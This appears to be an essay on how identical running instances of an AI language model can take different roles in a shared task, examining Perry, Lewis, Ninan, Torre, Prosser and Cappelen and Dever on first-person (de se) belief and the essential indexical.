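# Coordination among identical copies of an AI model and the role of first-person self-location

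## Copies of a model and the puzzle of acting differently

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and on its context, the text it has received and produced so far. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has it can run the model many times, on many machines at once. Each run has its own context and is called an instance of the model.

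When several instances of a model work on one task, they usually have to do different things. One might write a program while another tests it. Yet they come from the same file and may have the same beliefs and the same goal. People commonly explain what someone does by what that person believes and wants, but beliefs and goals that the copies share don't seem to explain why they act differently. Philosophers have worked on a closely related problem in humans since the 1960s, and much of their debate is about what a person adds by thinking "I".

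### What counts as a copy

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, note that a provider can route successive inputs of one conversation to servers in New York, Texas and California, and that a single chip can process several conversations in parallel. They therefore separate the model (architecture plus weights) from the physical instance, which is a piece of hardware running the model for a while, and from the virtual instance, which is the model as it takes part in one conversation, on whatever hardware. The virtual instance, "instance" for short, has the context and produces the actions, so it is what has to take a role. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, instead ties the entity a user addresses to the conversation's thread of memory, which can continue even when the service swaps one model for another halfway through. On both accounts, two separate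 conversations with one model involve two such entities.

Whether two instances are "the same AI" depends on what one is counting. Two runs of one model file use the same weights. People also often use one name for models that a company has fine-tuned differently from a common ancestor, even though their weights differ.

Instances with the same weights may have different contexts. Suppose a user asks an instance to write a parser (the part of a program that reads its input and works out the input's structure) and then to test it in the same conversation. During testing, the model has access to the earlier text and to the intermediate results it stored for each piece of that text, which it uses to produce the next piece. If the user instead pastes the finished parser into a new conversation, the weights are the same, but the tester has only the code and none of the stored results from writing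 it.

Instances with separate contexts can still share a memory, such as a set of notes that all of them read and write. They can also share a reward, the score that training pushes the model to increase. If two instances write a program together, a developer might score them jointly on whether the finished program works, or score each on its own piece. Only joint scoring gives each instance an incentive to help the other. A single set of weights can also play two opponents in a game, with a different reward for each player. Similarly, a model trained in one way to write code and in another to criticise it may behave almost like two agents, depending on which job it is given in its context.

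Copies of a model count as identical in this puzzle if they have the same weights, beliefs and goals, even if they have received different text. Copies that have also received the same text are exactly alike, which is a stronger condition.

Claims about a model's beliefs need some caution, and Chalmers writes of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". But Beckmann and Butlin observe that even someone who treats a model's mental states as a useful fiction has to say which entity they belong to. The problem of coordination likewise does not depend on models really having mental states, because it arises for anyone who predicts what instances will do from what they appear to believe and want.

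There is also no agreement on what "I" refers to when a model writes it. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) trains models on five different answers, including the weights, the model family, and the single running process with its live context. If "I" refers to the process, another process running the same context is a different individual. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) reports a list of six answers, including the collective and the character. In a conversation reproduced in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), a user tells Anthropic's model Claude about a similar conversation with another instance in a second window, and Claude replies that both may be equally valid manifestations of one AI. Some philosophers hold that instances are parts of a single agent. The puzzle assumes the simpler reading, that each instance's "I" refers to that instance.

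### The puzzle

Instances 1 and 2 of one model both have the goal of producing a working program. The program needs a parser and a set of tests, and each instance has time for one job. The work succeeds if one writes the parser and the other writes the tests, but fails if both do the same job. The instances need complementary actions, meaning different actions that achieve the shared goal only in combination. Both have all this information, and both believe that instance 1 is to write the parser and instance 2 the tests.

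The difficulty fits in four lines:

1. Beliefs and goals explain action.
2. The two copies have the same beliefs and the same goals.
3. So the two copies should act alike.
4. Yet they must act differently, or the work fails.

Claim 3 should follow from 1 and 2 because explanations of this kind rest on generalisations. According to Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, someone who predicts an action combines the knowledge that an agent has certain attitudes (beliefs, desires and the like) with a law that anyone with those attitudes will, other things being equal, have a motive to act in a certain way. The "other things being equal" covers irrationality, weakness of will and a better means to the same end, and instances 1 and 2 don't differ in any of these respects. So if a law and their attitudes together imply that one instance will write the parser, they imply that the other will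 too.

Ninan develops the point with a case adapted from the philosopher John Perry. Al and Betty are hiking, and a bear starts to chase Al. Both believe that the bear will leave if Al rolls up in a ball, and both want it to leave. Al rolls up in a ball. It would be bizarre for Betty to do the same. Neither is confused about who is who or ignorant of anything that matters. A list of their relevant beliefs and desires that referred to everyone by name would be the same for both, yet they are moved to act differently.

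The three main views of the copies part ways over the premises:

- Philosophers who hold that taking a role requires a first-person thought reject premise 2 as it stands, because instance 1 has to believe something it would express as "I am instance 1" and instance 2 has to believe something else.
- Those who think an impersonal plan is enough qualify premise 1: beliefs and goals explain action only together with what each copy is in a position to do, so the same attitudes can lead to different acts.
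- Those who treat the copies as a single agent, or as a "we", qualify premise 1 by attaching it to the group, whose one set of beliefs and goals can explain different acts by different members.

### The shopper and the two gods

An indexical is a word or thought, such as "I", "now" or "here", whose reference depends on who uses it, when and where. A self-locating belief is a belief about who, where or when one is, the kind one would express with an indexical. Philosophers call the first-person sort *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". An impersonal belief contains no indexical and refers to everyone, including the thinker, by name or description.

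The standard example comes from Perry's *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979). Perry once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. The trail grew thicker with each circuit. When he realised that the sack was in his own cart, he stopped and straightened it. He stopped because he had come to believe something new, which he would express as "I am making a mess".

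Perry asks whether any other words could replace that "I" and still explain why he stops. His name is not enough, because the belief that John Perry is making a mess explains his stopping only if he also believes "I am John Perry", which brings back the "I". A description has the same problem. If he thinks of himself as the only bearded philosopher in a Safeway west of the Mississippi, he must still believe that he is that philosopher. He might even be wrong about the description, having shaved that morning and gone to a different shop, and still be right that he is making a mess. Pointing at the right man is not enough either. If Perry saw his own reflection in a mirror and took it for somebody else, he could correctly think "he is making a mess" and push his cart faster instead of stopping.

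The same problem arises with time. A professor believes all morning that the department meeting starts at noon, but he sits still. At noon he gets up because he has come to believe that the meeting starts *now*.

Perry called indexicals like these essential because replacing them destroys the explanation, or at least requires a further assumption that contains an indexical. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) still maintained that some indexicals are essential in the sense he had meant. The later debate concerns a broader claim, the essential indexical thesis, that any full explanation of an intentional action must include indexical attitudes. Ninan points out that this thesis is separate from the question of what content self-locating beliefs have, and that neither obviously settles the other.

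The shopper still has many ordinary facts to learn. To remove that complication, Lewis (1979) imagined two gods in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* who know every impersonal truth about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Neither knows which god he is. Lewis suggests that perhaps each sees every part of the world equally well and so cannot tell where he is looking from. If one of them found out that he was the god on the tallest mountain, he would learn something new, even though he already knew every impersonal truth.

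When the god on the tallest mountain says "I am on the tallest mountain", his sentence expresses a fact about the world. Lewis accepts that the god already knows this fact, since he knows every fact about the world. But the god does not know that his sentence expresses it, because the same words would be false if the other god said them.

Two instances would be in the gods' position if each had a complete description of the system, including the plan and every instance's number, but nothing that marked which instance was reading it. The puzzle does not depend on such ignorance, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) separates arguments from ignorance, such as the one about the gods, from arguments from difference, such as the one about the hikers, in which Betty lacks no information. Even if instances 1 and 2 each know which one they are, it is still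 unclear what that knowledge consists in and whether it is what makes them act.

### Centered worlds and belief states

A common account of belief treats the content of a belief as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. Believing that the program works, for example, means believing that the actual world is one of those in which it works. This account can't represent each god's ignorance of which god he is, because both gods have already narrowed the possibilities to a single world.

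Lewis's remedy is to mark a position inside each world. He found the device in the philosopher W. V. Quine, who had considered a cat running from a dog and wanting to be on a roof. Some worlds hold two such cats, one safe on a roof and the other in the dog's jaws. Does the cat want such a world? It depends on which cat it is. So Lewis pairs each world with one of its inhabitants and handles time by treating a person as a series of brief stages. The usual form today is a triple ⟨w, t, i⟩ of a world, a time and an individual, called a centered world, and the content of a belief is a set of these. Two beliefs from the running example show the difference:

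- "Instance 1 writes the parser" = {⟨w, t, i⟩ : in w, instance 1 writes the parser}
- "I am instance 1" = {⟨w, t, i⟩ : in w at t, i is instance 1}

The set for the impersonal belief contains either every triple from a given world or none, because who is at the center makes no difference. The set for the self-locating belief contains the triple centered on instance 1 but not the one from the same world centered on instance 2. Lewis also describes a self-locating belief as ascribing a property to oneself, in this case the property of being instance 1, and the two descriptions are equivalent.

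Centered worlds matter for choice as well. Lewis borrows Perry's character Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in a library. Lingens has worked out that he is one of two lost amnesiacs. One is in the Stanford library, where the way out is down, and the other is in the Widener library, where it is up. Each man may go up or down, which makes four kinds of world, and Lingens may be either man, which makes eight cases. In the world where both go down, Lingens gets out if he is the Stanford man and stays lost if he is the Widener man, so the same world contains a good case and a bad one. A theory that attached values only to whole worlds would leave out what he is trying to decide. Lewis says that decision theory needs very little change beyond attaching probabilities and values to centered worlds.

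Perry distinguished what a person believes from the state in which the person believes it, and left the contents of belief unchanged. All shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" are in the same belief state, and we expect each of them to look in his cart. But they believe different things, because each belief is about a different shopper. Anyone can believe of Perry that he is making a mess, but only Perry can believe it by being in the "I am making a mess" state. The professor believes the same thing about noon all day, but in a series of states that suit first preparing, then walking down the hall, and later apologizing.

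The two accounts sort the same pairs of thoughts differently:

| Thoughts of the two instances | Lewis: content | Perry: what they believe | Perry: belief state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each thinks "I am to write the parser" | same | different | same |
| Instance 1 thinks "I am to write the parser"; instance 2 thinks of it, "you are to write the parser" | different | same | different |

In the first row, both instances start work on the parser and the work fails, while in the second they can divide it. Lewis would explain this by a difference in the content of their beliefs. On his view, premise 2, that the copies have the same beliefs, is false whenever each has located itself correctly. Perry can accept that the copies believe the same things about the parser, and would instead restate premise 1 in terms of belief states. Lewis granted that Perry's scheme works as well as his own and objected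 only that it was more complicated. Ninan sees the two as closely related and doesn't choose between them.

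## The case that taking a role requires a first-person thought

Lewis and Perry describe the first-person part of a belief differently, but both use it to explain what people do. Philosophers who build on their work would expect neither instance 1 nor instance 2 to start on the tests until one of them believes "I am instance 2", even though both believe "Instance 2 writes the tests" and both want a working program.

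Most arguments for this view are about what else must differ between two agents who act differently. The broadest argument is instead about what a single agent needs in order to act on anything at all.

### The bear and the two hikers

The story of Al, Betty and the bear goes back to Perry's *Frege on Demonstratives* (1977). In his version both people act. The threatened one rolls up in a ball while the other runs to get help. If both thought "a bear is about to attack me", both would roll up and stay still.

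Perry was arguing with the logician Gottlob Frege, who held that the thought a sentence expresses is its sense, roughly the way the sentence presents its subject matter. Perry separated the thought from the sense, an early version of his distinction between what people believe and the state in which they believe it. He treated the sense as a rule for picking out a person or a time in a given situation, so that "I" picks out the speaker, and "yesterday" the day before the one on which somebody says it. Behaviour depends on the sense, so two people who have the same thought about the bear through different senses behave differently.

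The bear case is also a simple example of coordination, although Perry didn't use it for that. The two people share an impersonal belief about whom the bear will attack, and presumably a wish that he survive. Without any discussion, the threatened one lies still and the other runs for help. If both lay still, nobody would come, and if both ran, the threatened one would lose whatever protection lying still gives him. More impersonal facts would not help either of them choose what to do. The example of the parser and the tests has the same structure, except that the roles are assigned by a plan instead of by the bear.

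The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this reasoning a general form. Two agents can share all their relevant beliefs of the ordinary sort, which are either true for everyone in their world or false for everyone, and still differ in some important way in what they believe. So some states of belief are not of the ordinary sort. The same reasoning works for desires. If A wants to lead and B wants to follow, both favour exactly the same worlds, those in which A leads and B follows, but their desires make them behave differently.

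Perry put his conclusion in general terms, as a claim about what explains and predicts human action, but he offered it as the barest sketch. The bear example supports a claim about one pair of people, that the thoughts they share can't explain why one curls up and the other runs. It doesn't show that every action needs a thought with an "I" in it. Some readers took Perry to mean that a person needs a kind of mental word "now" before she can have the belief that sends her off to a meeting, but he later wrote that he had not claimed this.

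### From different actions to different contents

One explanation of the hikers' behaviour is that they believe different things, in whatever sense of "what they believe" matters for action. Torre (2018), in *In Defense of De Se Content*, argues that no other explanation works. He defines de se beliefs only by a readiness to express them with "I" or "my", a definition sceptics can accept. He counts two people as having the same de se belief if they would express it in sentences with the same rule of meaning. Everyone who would sincerely say "I am in the basement" therefore has the same de se belief, including those who are wrong.

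In Torre's example, David's trousers catch fire while Susan is standing nearby. David announces it with the word "my", and Susan, who has seen it happen, says "your". David stops, drops and rolls. Susan runs for the fire extinguisher. The argument has four steps:

1. Two subjects have different de se beliefs.
2. Then they act differently, or have dispositions to act differently.
3. Explaining that difference requires a difference in the content of their beliefs.
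4. So the contents of their beliefs differ.

The second step follows almost directly from the definition, since a readiness to utter different sentences is already a difference in disposition. The argument depends mainly on the third step, which Torre defends by considering other possible explanations of why David rolls and Susan runs.

Cappelen and Dever's *Action Without the First Person Perspective* (2017) describes a model from their earlier book against the essential indexical thesis. In this model, every agent has an inventory of actions it can perform, and an intention leads to action only when it matches something in that inventory. David and Susan could share every relevant belief and desire, including the desire that David put out the fire, but only David would roll to put it out, because "David rolls" is in his inventory and not in hers.

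Torre replies with a case in which Susan can also make David roll, because a wireless link connects her neurons to the part of his brain that controls his movements. Susan and David now have the same impersonal beliefs, desires and available action, but Susan still does nothing because she doesn't know that she can make him roll. Similarly, a lecturer may wait outside a locked classroom for someone to bring the key while it is in his own pocket. An agent therefore also needs beliefs about what it can do, and Torre doubts that anyone can state those beliefs entirely in the third person.

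The wireless link is less fanciful for copies of a model. If instance 1 can send instructions to instance 2, then both can ensure that instance 2 writes the tests, instance 2 by writing them and instance 1 by asking. But Torre's doubt needs more support than he gives it. Susan might acquire the impersonal belief "Susan can make David roll". To show that this is not enough, Torre would have to add that she does not realise she is Susan. He could add this, but the example would then depend on Susan not knowing who she is, and an advantage of the original fire example was that it involved no such ignorance.

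The philosopher Robert Stalnaker accepts that self-locating beliefs are special but denies that they have a special content. In his example, Albert is in the kitchen and Boris is in the basement, and both know this. They believe the same propositions, but the belief that Boris is in the basement is self-locating only for Boris, because the two are situated differently. That difference could also explain why Boris goes to unload the washing machine while Albert loads the dishwasher.

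Torre finds two difficulties here. In one case, Boris believes at two o'clock that he himself is in the basement. In a variant of the story, he has forgotten his name, so at two o'clock he believes only that Boris is in the basement. The person and the time are the same in both cases, so the content of the beliefs, not the situation, must explain the difference. Torre then asks why content doesn't also explain the difference between Boris and Albert.

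The second difficulty is that Stalnaker's account, which was meant to make it simple for two people to agree, implies that Boris and Albert believe different things when both believe that Boris is in the basement. Stalnaker agrees that two beliefs of one person at one time have different contents if they differ in significance for that person, so Boris's beliefs "I am in the basement" and "Boris is in the basement" have different contents. Stalnaker also wants Albert's belief that Boris is in the basement to have the same content as Boris's "I am in the basement". Albert's belief therefore differs in content from Boris's belief "Boris is in the basement".

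The first difficulty also applies to instance 2. Even with the whole plan in its context, it has a reason to open the test file only if it knows which instance it is. It runs on the same hardware at the same time and has the same tools whether or not it knows this, so its location in the system can't be the whole explanation.

Perry's own answer, that David and Susan believe the same thing but are in different belief states, also looks like a rival to step 3. Torre thinks the disagreement is only about words. One can classify belief states by sets of centered worlds, just as Lewis classifies contents. Belief states capture the sense in which two people who each think "I am the tallest person in the room" believe alike. They can also represent someone's predicament well or badly. When David's trousers are on fire, he represents his predicament better by thinking "my trousers are on fire" than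 by thinking "his trousers are on fire" about a man in a mirror whom he doesn't recognize as himself. Torre argues that states that do all this have content, whatever Perry calls them.

So far Torre has argued only that David's and Susan's beliefs differ in content, which might be a difference in some ordinary belief. To show that it is not, he considers propositions with two features. They are true everywhere in a world if they are true anywhere in it, and anyone with the right concepts can believe them. "Bananas contain potassium" is an example. The argument against an explanation in terms of such propositions also works for the two instances:

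- Suppose that what makes instance 2 think "I am instance 2" is its belief in some proposition P of this sort, which instance 1 does not believe.
- Instance 2's thought is true, so P should be true as well.
- Instance 1 can also come to believe P, and since P is true everywhere, instance 1 would then believe something true.
- But if believing P is what makes an instance think "I am instance 2", instance 1 would now think so too, and it would be wrong.

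The first-person thought therefore can't consist in believing P. In practice, if a sentence in a shared set of notes is true whoever reads it, an instance can't work out from that sentence alone which instance it is. It needs something further that the other instance does not share.

Torre leaves open what this further content is. It might be a thought that only one thinker can have, as Frege held when he wrote that everyone is present to himself in a primitive way in which he is present to nobody else. Perry objected that he saw no reason to believe in such a primitive aspect of a person, and that Frege would need another one for every moment to account for "now". The further content could instead be something that both thinkers can think but that is true of one and false of the other, such as Lewis's property of being instance 2. Lewis's option is more natural for copies of a model because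 it does not require identical copies to have private ways of appearing to themselves.

Torre concludes that whenever two agents differ in their first-person beliefs, the contents of their beliefs differ too, and some of that content helps explain what the agents do. He doesn't argue that an agent with no first-person beliefs would be unable to act.

### Agreement and explanation

The argument about David and Susan works only if each rival account fails. In *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, Ninan instead looks for a direct conflict between two jobs that philosophers give to contents. He first agrees with the sceptics that the messy shopper does not show that first-person beliefs raise a problem of their own. Cappelen and Dever had matched that case with a story about someone who follows a trail in a supermarket looking for Clark Kent and keeps passing Superman. On learning that they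 are the same man, the pursuer tells Superman to clean up after himself. New information changes the pursuer's behaviour, just as it changed Perry's, although nobody in this story was wrong about who he himself was. Both stories look like instances of a general puzzle, going back to Frege, about how someone can believe something of a thing under one name and not under another.

Torre and Weber (2019) reply in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles* that objective information is enough to resolve Frege's puzzle but not the first-person one. "Superman is Clark Kent" helps anyone who reads it, but "The messy shopper is John Perry" helps Perry only if he knows that he is John Perry.

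Ninan's own argument avoids the matter by using the bear, where nobody lacks information. He states two principles:

- **Agreement.** Two people agree on something, in virtue of a belief that each has, exactly when the two beliefs have the same content. The same goes for agreeing about how they would like things to be.
- **Explanation.** Agents whose relevant beliefs and desires have the same contents will, other things being equal, act alike.

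The first principle is how people usually think of sharing a view, and the second is the general claim behind premise 1 of the puzzle. When the threatened hiker thinks "it is chasing me" and his companion thinks "it is chasing you", they agree, so by the first principle their beliefs have the same content. They also agree that the bear will maul the threatened hiker unless he curls up, and neither wants him to be mauled. The threatened hiker curls up because of these beliefs and this desire. His companion has attitudes with the same contents, so by the second principle the companion should curl up too. The companion doesn't, so the two principles can't both be true.

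The same argument applies to the copies. Instance 1 thinks "I am to write the parser", and instance 2 thinks of instance 1, "you are to write the parser". They agree on this and on the rest of the plan, and each has the goal of making the plan succeed. If these shared beliefs and this shared goal explain why instance 1 starts on the parser, instance 2 should start on it too.

Ninan considers the reply that the explanation of the hiker's behaviour left something out. If the hiker had had a very strong standing desire never to curl up, for instance, the same beliefs would not have moved him. Perhaps his companion has such a desire, or lacks a belief that nobody mentioned. Ninan answers that, by the first principle, any such difference would be something on which the two fail to agree, and they need not disagree about anything. They act differently because they take themselves to be different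 people in a situation that both describe in the same way. This answer is easier to accept for copies. Two people always differ in temperament and history, so one can suspect a hidden difference, but instances 1 and 2 have the same weights, and the puzzle gives them the same beliefs and goals.

Cappelen and Dever's inventory of actions suggests a different reply, that other things are not equal because the companion cannot perform the action "the threatened hiker curls up". Ninan's answer to this is simpler than Torre's. There is also the plain action of curling up, which any number of people can perform, and it would be absurd to deny that two agents can ever do the same thing. Since the companion can curl up too, a difference in ability does not explain why only one of them does. The two instances differ even less in ability. One person may be able to lift a heavy bag of sand that another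 can't, but instances of one model with the same tools can each write a parser and write tests.

Ninan also argues that two beliefs can be alike for the purposes of agreement and yet lead to different actions only if at least one of them is first-person (de se). If he is right, the sceptics can't reproduce the bear case using beliefs about Superman instead of first-person beliefs.

Ninan concludes that no single kind of content can both capture what people agree on and explain what they do. If he is right, describing two copies as having "the same beliefs" may not be enough to predict their behaviour. But he explicitly sets aside whether agency requires de se (first-person) attitudes. His argument concerns the theory of content, and someone could accept it while holding that some agents act without such attitudes.

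### Acting without first having to find oneself

Prosser (2015), in *Why Are Indexicals Essential?*, argues that first-person thought is necessary for action, without comparing two agents who agree. He accepts much of what the sceptics say, including that first-person thought doesn't need a special kind of content and that indexical words are not what matters, since speakers of a language without any could still act. His claim is about how an agent represents its own relations to the things around it.

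Smith and Jones sit facing each other, and both want Smith's arm to go up. Smith can just raise it, but Jones has to do something else, such as reach across and lift it. What each can do depends on his relation to the arm, and an agent with no information about such relations could succeed only by moving at random and getting lucky. People rely on information about where things are in relation to them to decide which hand to use or whether to bend down in a doorway.

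But having the information is not enough, because Lewis's two gods know everything about how each of them stands to every object and still can't use it. Prosser thinks they don't have the information in the right form, and he illustrates this with a very simple animal.

The animal lives on a line and eats small objects by shooting out its tongue when one is a metre away. An observer who wanted to react at the same moment would have to detect the positions of both the object and the animal, but the animal needs to detect only the object. If it navigates by sound, for example, it can shoot out its tongue whenever an echo returns quickly enough. Prosser calls such a representation *first-person redundant* because it concerns a relation between the animal and something else, but the animal can use it without representing itself. People have such representations all the time. Someone who lifts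 a suitcase can judge that it is heavy without comparing its weight with her own strength, although she would have to compare its weight with another person's strength to judge whether it was heavy for them.

Prosser then argues that action depends on representations of this kind. Write R(S, o) for an ordinary representation that a person S stands in relation R to an object o, the kind that anyone can have. Write R({S}, o) for the first-person redundant representation of the same fact, which S might put into words as "o is to the left". The argument is a regress:

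1. To act on o, S must represent some relation in which S stands to o.
2. Suppose S has only the ordinary representation, R₁(S, o). Then S knows no more than anyone else who wants to make S act on o, and would have to go about it as they would, by doing something to S.
3. To do something to S, S must represent some relation in which S stands to S.
4. If that representation is also ordinary, R₂(S, S), then S is again in everyone else's position and needs a third, R₃, and so on.
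5. The series ends only with a first-person redundant representation, so S can't act without one.

Here, S is instance 2 and o is the test file. Both instances have read that instance 2 has the test file open. If they had only this information, both would know that the way to get the tests is to have instance 2 type them, and each would have to find a way to make instance 2 type. Reading more facts about instance 2, such as which commands it responds to, would not change this. Instance 2 avoids the problem when it represents the file simply as open, without representing whose file it is, and begins to type.

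This supports the first-person view, but perhaps less than its holders would like. The animal on the line meets Prosser's condition without any idea of itself, and he says that the regress would arise even if the agent were unaware of the representations and could not report them. So the state that ends the regress need not be a belief that one would express as "I am instance 2", and it may not refer to oneself. But the shared plan refers to instance 2 by name, and something has to connect that name with the bare state "the test file is open, so type". A belief that one is instance 2 would make the connection, though the regress doesn't show that only such a belief could.

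Prosser claims that humans commonly perform a class of actions that nobody can perform without a first-person redundant state. He leaves open whether this class includes every possible action. The exceptions he has in mind are god-like. A being outside space might change the world by specifying how it is to be, much as a chess player can specify a move. Such a being might not need to represent any relation between itself and the things it changes. But moving objects by thought alone would not automatically be an exception. To bring A and B together by moving A towards B, rather than B towards A, the agent would have to direct its will at A, and to do that it must be aware of standing in different relations to the two.

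Some software is more like the god than the chess player's hand. Suppose an instance only has to output "instance 2 writes the tests", and another program then makes it happen. The instance would have specified an outcome without saying anything about its own relation to it. Prosser anticipates this kind of case. He notes that specifying an outcome in order to bring it about is itself an action, and that one might argue it requires at least a minimal awareness of oneself as able to do it. He does not insist on this point, so his thesis covers only a class of actions.

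### From one pair of agents to every action

The essential indexical thesis covers every intentional action, so, as Cappelen and Dever point out, a single possible action with a complete impersonal explanation would refute it. The hikers, David and Susan, and the two instances are all examples in which an impersonal explanation seems to leave something out. But no number of such examples can rule out another kind of action that does have a complete impersonal explanation.

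A defender of the thesis can try to use Ninan's second principle to generalize from the examples. An instance working alone might have the plan "instance 1 writes the parser", and its impersonal beliefs seem to explain why it writes the parser. But one can always imagine a colleague, instance 2, who has the same impersonal beliefs and goals and would not write the parser. If an explanation must hold for anyone with the same attitudes, the explanation of what the lone instance did was incomplete. The argument no longer needs an actual pair of agents who act differently.

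The argument still works only for actions where it matters who performs them. Suppose the plan is for every instance to save its work when the disk is nearly full. An imagined colleague with the same beliefs would save its work too, so there is no difference in behaviour for a first-person belief to explain. Someone who thinks that saving one's work also takes a first-person state needs a different argument, such as Prosser's, and the state Prosser argues for may fall well short of a first-person belief.

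An incomplete explanation may also be missing something other than a belief. When two agents with the same impersonal attitudes do different things, something else about them must differ, but it could be how they are built or what input they receive. Torre argues against two such candidates, the actions available to an agent and its situation, but this does not rule out all the others. Cappelen and Dever say that they offered the inventory of actions only to show one way action could work, and that there are infinitely many others. The case for a first-person belief in instances 1 and 2 therefore depends on whether an arrangement without such a belief could send each instance to its own job, and whether what they then did would still count as acting on the plan.

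## The case that impersonal beliefs and intentions are enough

Cappelen and Dever hold that an agent can act intentionally without any first-person thought. If they are right, instance 2 could write the tests because it believes that instance 2 is supposed to write them and wants a working program, as long as something links that belief and desire to what it types. It would not need to believe "I am instance 2".

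In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Cappelen and Dever reject the view that indexicals are philosophically deep, which they call almost universally accepted. One chapter of the book is about action. Their 2017 draft paper adds new examples of agents without first-person thoughts and answers three critics of the book.

### The explanation without an "I"

The chapter on action argues against the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim, which reads, "Impersonal action rationalizations are necessarily incomplete because of a missing indexical component". A rationalization here explains an action by the beliefs and desires that made it reasonable, and it is impersonal if none of those beliefs and desires is indexical.

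Their main example is François, who ducks under a table to escape a bullet. Someone who accepts the claim would explain this with the attitudes on the left, and Cappelen and Dever with those on the right:

| | Personal explanation | Impersonal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Someone is about to shoot François | Someone is about to shoot François |
| Belief | I am François | |
| Belief (inferred) | Someone is about to shoot me | |
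| Desire | That nobody shoots me | That nobody shoots François |
| Belief | If I duck under the table, nobody will shoot me | If François ducks under the table, nobody will shoot him |
| Action | I duck under the table | François ducks under the table |

The impersonal explanation uses François's name throughout, so it doesn't need the belief "I am François" to connect the danger to the action. Cappelen and Dever think it is complete.

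They also give explanations that leave the agent out. Herman has a daughter, Nora. He believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He wants her not to get hurt, so he closes the door. None of these attitudes is about Herman under any name.

An explanation like Herman's would not divide work between copies. Suppose both instances believe that the program has no tests and want it to have some. That could explain why instance 2 writes tests, but it would equally lead instance 1 to write them, and then nobody would write the parser. When it matters who does what, the explanation has to name the agent, as François's does, and something has to connect that name to the right instance.

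### The Action Inventory Model

Philosophers might simply disagree about whether François's impersonal explanation is complete. Cappelen and Dever therefore describe a way an agent could work that would make it complete, which they call the Action Inventory Model:

1. The agent has a wide range of third-person beliefs and desires, about itself and about others.
2. These give rise to third-person intentions, such as the intention that François duck.
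3. The agent also has an action inventory, the range of actions it can perform.
4. It constantly tries to match its intentions with its inventory, and when it notices a match, it acts.
5. An intention that matches nothing in the inventory lies idle.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency* adds a second person, Anais, who has every attitude that the impersonal explanation attributes to François. Both intend that François duck. He ducks because "François ducks" is in his inventory of possible actions. It is not in hers, so her intention does not produce that action, and she may run for help instead. On this model, the two differ in what they can do but need not differ in what they believe or want.

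Cappelen and Dever regret that readers took the model as their theory of human action. They offered it as a proof of concept, because even one possible agent that worked this way would make the Impersonal Incompleteness Claim false. Their method for finding other such agents is to take any theory of action that includes first-person thoughts, remove those thoughts, and have a god do whatever the thoughts did.

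One version of the recipe uses a world in which objects never affect each other and a god causes everything that happens. When Jones wants a beer and believes there is one in the refrigerator, the god sends him there. A helpful god would send François under the table as soon as he believed that François was in danger and wanted him not to be. A less helpful god would wait until François also believed "I am François", and a stricter one would wait until he *knew* that François was in danger. Cappelen and Dever see no reason why every possible agent's world should have an unhelpful god.

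A critic could object that in this world the god acts and François doesn't. The reply is that we can make the god less and less like a person, until it is only a force that keeps the world going. Jones would still want a beer, believe there was one in the refrigerator and go to get it. We could not tell his world from ours.

Cappelen and Dever admit that impersonal action is in one sense trivially possible. If an action is any event that beliefs and desires cause, one can imagine a creature that scratches its nose whenever it wants a sandwich and believes that two and two make four. But many philosophers think that attitudes must cause an action in the right way, and this case hardly qualifies. So Cappelen and Dever need examples of agents enough like us to count as really acting.

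### Robbie and the executive

One of these agents is a robot called Robbie. His designers first give him basic movements, which an electric current triggers, and combine these into longer sequences such as lifting and walking. They then give him cameras, microphones and a GPS receiver, which he uses to build an objective map of the world. The map labels Robbie "R" and represents him in the same way as everything else. To put a book on a table, he finds the book nearest to R, reduces the distance between R and the book, and uses his limbs to move the book to the table.

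So far Robbie only follows commands, so the designers add goals, which are maps of how the world should be. Robbie compares these with his map of how the world is, and when the two are similar enough, he starts to change the world to fit the goal. Cappelen and Dever think this is full-fledged action. Robbie has no belief about which object he is, and anyone who thinks he isn't acting has to explain what he lacks without assuming that action requires such a belief.

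But suppose the designers build a second Robbie and put both in one room. If each map labels its own robot "R", the label refers to a different robot in each map, as an indexical does. If the robots share one map with the labels "R1" and "R2", the designers must make one robot measure distances from R1 and the other from R2, so the two no longer run the same program with the same settings. With only one robot, nobody would notice that the program had to treat one label specially.

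Cappelen and Dever say that Robbie does not strictly need to track R. If some of his limbs stay in one place, he can just track the objects around him and start moving when one of them reaches a certain spot. His designers rely on his limb being at that spot, and he doesn't have to represent that it is there. He would be very like Prosser's animal, which shoots out its tongue at the right echo without representing itself. Prosser counts the animal's state as a minimal kind of first-person representation, while Cappelen and Dever would say that Robbie has no first-person states. Part of the dispute is therefore about what to call such a state. Cappelen and Dever warn that if "first-person belief" just means whatever belief is enough for action, the claim they reject becomes true by definition.

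In another example, an executive called Jeeve Stobs is too busy thinking about cloud computing to keep track of where he is. When he says "Beer!", an assistant brings him one. When he says "Go to Palo Alto!", an assistant carries him to a car and drives him there. To answer the possible objection that he must at least know where his mouth is to give an order, the example has his assistants install equipment that reads his intentions directly from his brain.

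The assistants may need first-person beliefs of their own, but Cappelen and Dever think Stobs's actions would still be a counterexample. They also imagine that every assistant has an assistant, without end, so that nobody acts unaided. A defender could claim only that behind every action *someone* has a first-person belief, but Cappelen and Dever doubt that such a weak claim would be interesting.

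Instances of a model often have something like Stobs's assistants. An instance only produces text, and a surrounding program may turn that text into a command that edits a file or sends a message. But Stobs's assistants can carry his body to a car, whereas instance 2 writes the tests only if it produces the text itself, not if the surrounding program does. The program can still change what instance 2 reads or what happens to its output.

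### What an agent does not have to represent

Cappelen and Dever think the belief that Robbie and Stobs must have first-person thoughts rests on a common mistake, which they call the overrepresentation fallacy. Some actions succeed only if the agent stands in the right relation to something, and the mistake is to infer from this that the agent must represent that relation.

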